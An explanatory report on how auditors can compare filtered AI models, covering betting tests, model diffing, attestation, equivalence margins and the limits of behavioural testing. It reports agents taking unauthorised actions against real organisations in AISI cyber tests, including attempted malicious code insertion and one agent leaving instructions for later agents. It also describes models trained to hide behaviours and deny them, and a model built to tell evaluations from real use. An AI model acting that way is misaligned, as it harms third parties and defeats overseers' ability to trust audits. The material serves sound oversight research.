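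In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others use) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. If they block every one, an auditor who counts completed attacks through the public service will find none from either model. In AISI's view, the main weakness of the simulated runs is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently.

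AISI ran a harder test later in the year, again with safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. These tests compare the underlying models, under what AISI describes as "conditions that do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". Measuring how the deployed systems differ would require the same runs with the classifiers on.

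Switching off a classifier doesn't remove the model's own refusal training. Some developers also keep a *helpful-only* version, which lacks most of that training. Its weights differ from the public model's, so two helpful-only models may differ by more or by less than their public versions do.

Testing without filters can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with open internet access and the classifiers off. In 10 of these attempts, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will review its own procedures for outside testing.

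The incident also shows that comparing agents statistically can be difficult. The unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02 for that difference, but it assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

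### What access to the weights adds

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its internal activations, change them and train the model further. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much some of these abilities help in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour.

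An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus completing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuing a supplied opening | 51.6% |
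| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote a varied set of inputs for the three best tools. When the agent had to write its own, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. The five white-box tools, which use the model's internals, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 3.5 points for models with the stronger training. The honesty tool did badly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

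These results do not show that a filtered chat service gives an auditor enough access. The best tools were black-box, but they required control over the model's input and the start of its answer, which ordinary chat services often do not offer. The models also had no output filter. Ordinary chat, the closest match to an outside auditor's position, failed in almost two-thirds of runs.

White-box tools may help more when the auditor wants to compare two models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. That agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. Their own agent examined one model at a time. They caution that they deliberately gave their models narrow behaviours, which may make the models easier to audit than ones whose faults develop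 during ordinary training.

Some differences may be detectable only with access to a model's internals. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that passed the same behavioural safety tests as the originals but were much easier to push into harmful behaviour by changing their internal state.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so testing misses rare failures. The results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations of a model's decisions that rely only on its outputs are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues also write that black-box access "does not allow input or output filters to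 be studied separately".

They therefore recommend access to the weights, or at least the ability to run any test on the model without copying it. They also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

Cen and Alur put more weight on black-box evidence. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so neither is enough to determine how the released model behaves, whereas answers to an auditor's queries come from the system itself. Black-box tests are also cheaper, protect trade secrets and still work when the developer changes the model's design, so one standard audit can cover many systems. Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They would add access, such as to log-probabilities, when the hypothesis being tested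 requires it.

Neither paper claims that black-box access is always enough, but they differ on where an audit should start and how much the auditor should have to justify. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for greater scrutiny, because the auditor may not know in advance which problems to look for. Cen and Alur start with queries and add only the access that a defined test requires. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because audits tailored to every system would not scale.

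When services are filtered, queries are enough to test whether two deployed systems differ, but not whether their underlying models differ in the answers the filter blocks. Cen and Alur's approach would justify asking for more access to test the latter. Their statement that black-box evidence can be "definitively attributed to the AI system" is true of the deployed system as a whole, but not of the model inside it.

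Laws that require audits often leave the auditor's access and the audit's scope open. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An auditor of a filtered model faces a similar choice between auditing the model alone and auditing the deployed system.

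Other laws limit what auditors can demand. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year, and these audits "shall ensure an adequate level of confidentiality and professional secrecy". California's privacy law provides that nothing in its section on risk assessments "shall require a business to divulge trade secrets". As Cen and Alur describe them, none of these laws gives an auditor the right to test a model with its filter off.

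### Proof of which model answered

Even an auditor with the weights may not know whether the provider serves the public with the same weights. *Attestation* is technical proof of which model produced an answer. Without it, as *AuthPrint* explains, a provider can plausibly deny having used a harmful or defective model for any single query.

In cryptographic attestation, the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed weights produced that answer, again without revealing them. Generating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, which makes these proofs expensive for large models.

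Hardware attestation uses fewer resources, but the auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer. A protected part of the chip calculates a code from the software and weights loaded into it, then signs the code with a key built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the model under test.

Attestation proves which model ran but doesn't show how it behaves. If the identifying code changes between two rounds, the model or its software has changed. Changing one weight alters the code as much as replacing the whole model, so the auditor still needs a behavioural test to measure the effect. If the code for the weights stays the same, the provider may still have altered the filter, the standing instructions or the sampling settings. Separate codes for each part would show which one had changed. Each proof covers only the answer it comes with, so the auditor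 needs one for every answer in the sample.

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model but no attestation can test the service with prompts. In experiments with the small model GPT-2, *Trust from afar* found that the choice of prompts affected detection more than the type of modification did. A service that switched between models could pass one kind of test, but a single test that mixed several kinds detected it.

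A provider may also recognise auditors and give them a different system from the one the public gets. To check for this, the auditor can send some newly written prompts from ordinary paid accounts, at varied times, and use a two-sample test to compare the answers with those from the official audit account.

Ordinary accounts do not have filter-off access, so using it requires an extra step. The auditor can ask the provider to run the filter over the unfiltered answers, then compare the results with the answers ordinary accounts receive. A clear difference would suggest that the provider supplied a different model, filter or settings. A match is weaker evidence, because a substitute that differed from the public model only in its blocked answers would also match. To rule that out, the auditor needs either attestation or matching records of blocked answers from the public service.

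## Judging what a difference, or no difference, shows

With enough answers, a two-sample test will detect harmless differences as well as important ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview release. The preview put tables in 13.9% of its answers and the stable version in 0.7%. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, about 60 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect this difference. Table use would hardly matter to a safety evaluator, so after a positive result the auditor still has to find out which behaviour changed and by how much.

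### Testing one behaviour against a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, have the auditor choose one behaviour in advance and decide how much change to tolerate. Their test works like a series of bets:

1. The auditor sets a tolerance ε and starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. The auditor sends a new prompt to both models. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour, such as toxicity, giving b for the old model and b′ for the new one.
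3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The auditor multiplies the stake by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/e^ε.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor reports a change at the 5% significance level. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the auditor returns to step 2.

The distance between the models is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, each step multiplies the stake by at most (1 + ε)/e^ε on average, which is never more than 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every batch would raise that rate well above 5%.

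Suppose a behaviour is either present or absent, and the old model shows it 10% of the time and the new one 20%. The network outputs 0.2 when the behaviour is absent and −0.2 when it is present. With no tolerance, the stake rises by 40% when only the new model shows the behaviour, falls by 40% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Nine rises without a fall would take the stake past 20. On each prompt, it has an 18% chance of rising and an 8% chance of falling, so it typically reaches 20 after about 150 prompts.

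A tolerance makes the test slower. If the network's outputs are limited to ±0.2, tolerating a rise of two percentage points means setting ε to 0.008, and the test takes about 260 prompts. Tolerating five points cancels the expected growth completely, so the test may never detect the ten-point rise. Limiting the outputs to ±0.05 solves this, but detection then takes about 800 prompts. An auditor who sets a tolerance should therefore simulate how often the test detects changes somewhat larger than the tolerance.

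Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. When they compared a model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

They also suggest ways to choose the tolerance, such as setting it to the distance the scores move when the same model runs with different sampling settings. With this tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, because the models' answers had become more toxic. One of the five, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. In two cases at higher tolerances, the test flagged a model in 3 of 24 runs even though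 the model's estimated distance was within the tolerance. That is above the 5% limit, but a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would give three or more false positives in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

The test needs a reliable score for the behaviour, which is hard to design for something like deception. Richter and colleagues caution that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger. With a filter in place, the result depends on how the auditor scores blocked answers. If the filter blocks every answer with the behaviour and shows a notice, the auditor can score each notice as 1, and the example above works as before. If the filter resamples instead, every score is 0 and the stake never changes.

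Later studies use similar betting tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated audits of services that substitute one model for another. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. When only the temperature differed, the test detected the change in fewer than 1% of runs of 200 queries. The study treats an audit that ends without a detection as indeterminate, not as a pass. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) covers scores that cost money, such as human ratings. Its method predicts a score for every prompt, then corrects the predictions using true scores bought for a selection of prompts, weighting each correction to account for that prompt's chance of being selected.

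### Describing what changed

An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to score can use *model diffing*, which searches for systematic differences between two models and describes them. In the black-box version, a language model reads answers from both models and describes a possible difference. The auditor then checks whether that difference also appears in fresh answers.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by topic and propose one difference for each group from about 20 pairs of answers. They then give a second language model the proposal and new answers, without indicating which model wrote each answer, and it scores how well each answer fits the description of either model. They accept the proposal if the scores separate the two models, with a correction that limits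 the expected share of false proposals among those accepted to 5%.

When they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, at least one accepted proposal in every run described the persona. They then tested three real modifications on three sets of prompts. The table shows the average number of accepted proposals over three runs.

| Modification | Persona statements (135 proposals) | BOLD, sentences to complete (50) | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (15) |
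|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model with ten edited facts began bringing up politics, often about Albania or the Soviet Union, on prompts unrelated to either. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" showed almost no change.

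An accepted proposal may still be wrong, wholly or in part. At a 5% false-discovery rate, about five of the 108 accepted proposals could be false, and a true one may combine several traits when only some of them distinguish the models. The differences can also be slight. For the Harry Potter model, the accepted BOLD proposals correctly ranked a pair of answers, one from each model, only about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

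Kempf and colleagues report separately how often a described behaviour appears and how often it correctly identifies the model when it does. They tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The description "gives harmful advice" applied to only 3.4% of 500 new prompts, but whenever it applied, it correctly identified the fine-tuned model. That model's answers were also shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. If a filter had blocked all the harmful advice, an auditor would still have noticed the shorter answers but might have dismissed the update as a change of style.

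Both of these methods use fixed sets of prompts. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind built agents that write their own prompts, compare up to five answers at a time from each model, and have ten turns to find and check a difference. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, but Gemini 3 Pro added them only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

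The researchers describe the agents' false-positive rate on identical models as low. The agents' instructions set a 5% significance level, at which 50 runs on two copies of one model would still produce two or three false reports. Each agent also chooses what to test after seeing some answers, which can raise the rate. The researchers expect the rate to fall if one agent looks for differences and another checks them. An auditor can separate the two steps by testing every reported difference again on new prompts.

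Agents can also miss real differences. In tests with planted behaviours, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words, they were better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. When the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, one agent reported an unrelated difference instead.

Kempf's methods and Google DeepMind's agents both failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. They did find that its answers were shorter and plainer, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers to their prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers attribute the failure to the test model, because its side effects were easier to notice than the behaviour they were looking for. But real updates have side effects too, so an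 auditor could miss an important change in the same way.

### No difference found, or equivalent within a margin

A test may find no difference because it is too weak or because it doesn't compare the feature that differs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare answers by meaning instead of wording, so two differently worded recommendations of the same treatment count as nearly identical. They point out that a non-significant result therefore shows only that their measure detected no shift in meaning, and the full distributions of text may still differ.

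To show that two models are nearly the same in some respect, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so the auditor needs evidence to reject it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

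Suppose a filter blocks 5 of 100 answers from each model. The observed block rates are identical, but the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so the auditor has not shown that the true rates are close. With 1,000 answers from each model, of which the filter blocks 50 and 54, the interval runs from −1.23 to +2.03 points. The auditor can then conclude that the block rates are equivalent within a margin of 3 points, but not within a margin of 2.

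Showing equivalence within a smaller margin takes more answers. If both models have a true block rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 2,000 answers from each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 percentage points, and about 8,100 from each for 1 point. The auditor must also choose the margin before seeing the interval, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain it.

Richter's null hypothesis, by contrast, is that the change is within the tolerance, so a stake that never reaches 20 does not prove that the change is that small.

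### The rule of three

When a behaviour never appears in the sample, the auditor can still put an upper bound on its rate. If each answer has a probability p of showing the behaviour, the probability that none of n independent answers shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the *rule of three*, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a behaviour does not appear in 3,000 independent answers, its rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A service that answered a million similar prompts a day could still produce it almost 1,000 times daily.

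If the auditor collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, the 0.1% limit applies only to the average rate on those 100 prompts. As a sample of what users ask, the audit contains only 100 independent prompts. Even if 3% of users' prompts triggered the behaviour every time, a random set of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

The limit also covers only answers that passed the filter. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 prompts, the filter blocks 30 of the answers, and none of the other 2,970 shows the behaviour. In the worst case, all 30 blocked answers showed it, which would raise the 95% upper limit for the underlying model from 0.1% to about 1.4%. The auditor needs a count of blocked answers to calculate this higher limit.

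### Whether tests can identify a model's disposition

An auditor may want to conclude from a clean result that the new model is as safe as the old one everywhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish this kind of claim. He treats a model's disposition as a rule for how it would behave in every possible conversation, and makes three assumptions:

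1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of conversations.
2. Models can respond to cues that reveal whether they are under test.
3. There are two different dispositions that behave identically in the tested conversations and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's answers. Both dispositions give the same answers with the same probabilities in every tested conversation, so each possible transcript has the same probability under both. No analysis of the transcripts can distinguish the two dispositions, however many times the evaluator repeats the tests.

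The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which nearly states the conclusion. The first assumption makes the third plausible, because a finite test always leaves some conversations untried. The proof does not need the second. Two models with no information about tests would still satisfy the third assumption if they responded differently to one untested phrase, so the same proof would apply to them.

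If a model cannot distinguish an audit from ordinary use, the auditor can test it on prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and, if the behaviour never appears, use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs there. A model that can distinguish the two may behave differently with users than it does in the audit, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

Santos-Grueiro uses the data processing inequality to show that the TV between a model's behaviour under test and in use is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the model's inputs reveal about which situation it is in. If I is 0.005 (with natural logarithms), TV is at most 0.1. If I is zero, the model behaves the same in both situations. This is a further reason to send audit prompts from ordinary accounts and make them resemble ordinary requests.

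To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to output one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described normal use. The model gave the right label every time on new prompts. When he paraphrased the instructions, it was right only 15.9% of the time and usually produced neither label. So an auditor who varied the wording would have noticed something odd about this model.

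A common objection is that training favours simple dispositions, which would make a hidden switch unlikely. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to create one. But he trained the model for that purpose, so the experiment shows that such a switch is possible, not how often one would arise by accident. Similarly, the theorem rules out proving from behaviour alone that a model has no harmful disposition, but clean results may still be evidence against one.

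An output filter can hide differences between two models even in tested conversations, whereas without a filter, undetected differences can exist only in untested ones. Examining internal activations might distinguish the models, though Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods can do so reliably.

The argument does not weaken a positive result, because models that differ in the tested conversations are different whatever they might do in others.

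### What an audit report should contain

A reader can judge an audit only if its report gives enough detail to show what the auditor could have detected. At a minimum, it should include the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full list or the method of selection, the number of answers to each prompt, and any pilot prompts left out of the final test |
| Dates | When the auditor collected each round, with the model names and settings in use |
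| Filter version | The version and settings or, if the provider does not disclose them, any evidence that the filter stayed fixed |
| Block rates | The rate for each model on each set of prompts, with refusals, errors and retries counted separately |
| Noise floor | The difference between repeated rounds from the same model |
| Smallest detectable difference | The size of change that the test would detect with 80% power in filtered answers |
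| Multiple tests | Every behaviour and prompt set tested, including those without a result, and the correction used |
| Exact claim | The behaviour, prompts, dates and filter to which the conclusion applies, with a margin or confidence interval |

The correction should match the purpose of the audit. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, as in the earlier examples, suits an audit in which any false alarm would be a serious problem. Controlling the share of findings that are false, as Pope and colleagues do, misses fewer real changes, so it suits a first search that others will follow up. An auditor who checks the results repeatedly as they come in also needs a test designed for that, such as Richter's.

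In the example with 50 and 54 blocked answers, and a margin of 3 percentage points chosen in advance, evaluators could write: "On these 1,000 prompts, during these two weeks and behind this version of the filter, the models' block rates differed by less than 3 percentage points." This result would not show that the models are equally safe, because two models with equal block rates can have blocked answers of very different severity.
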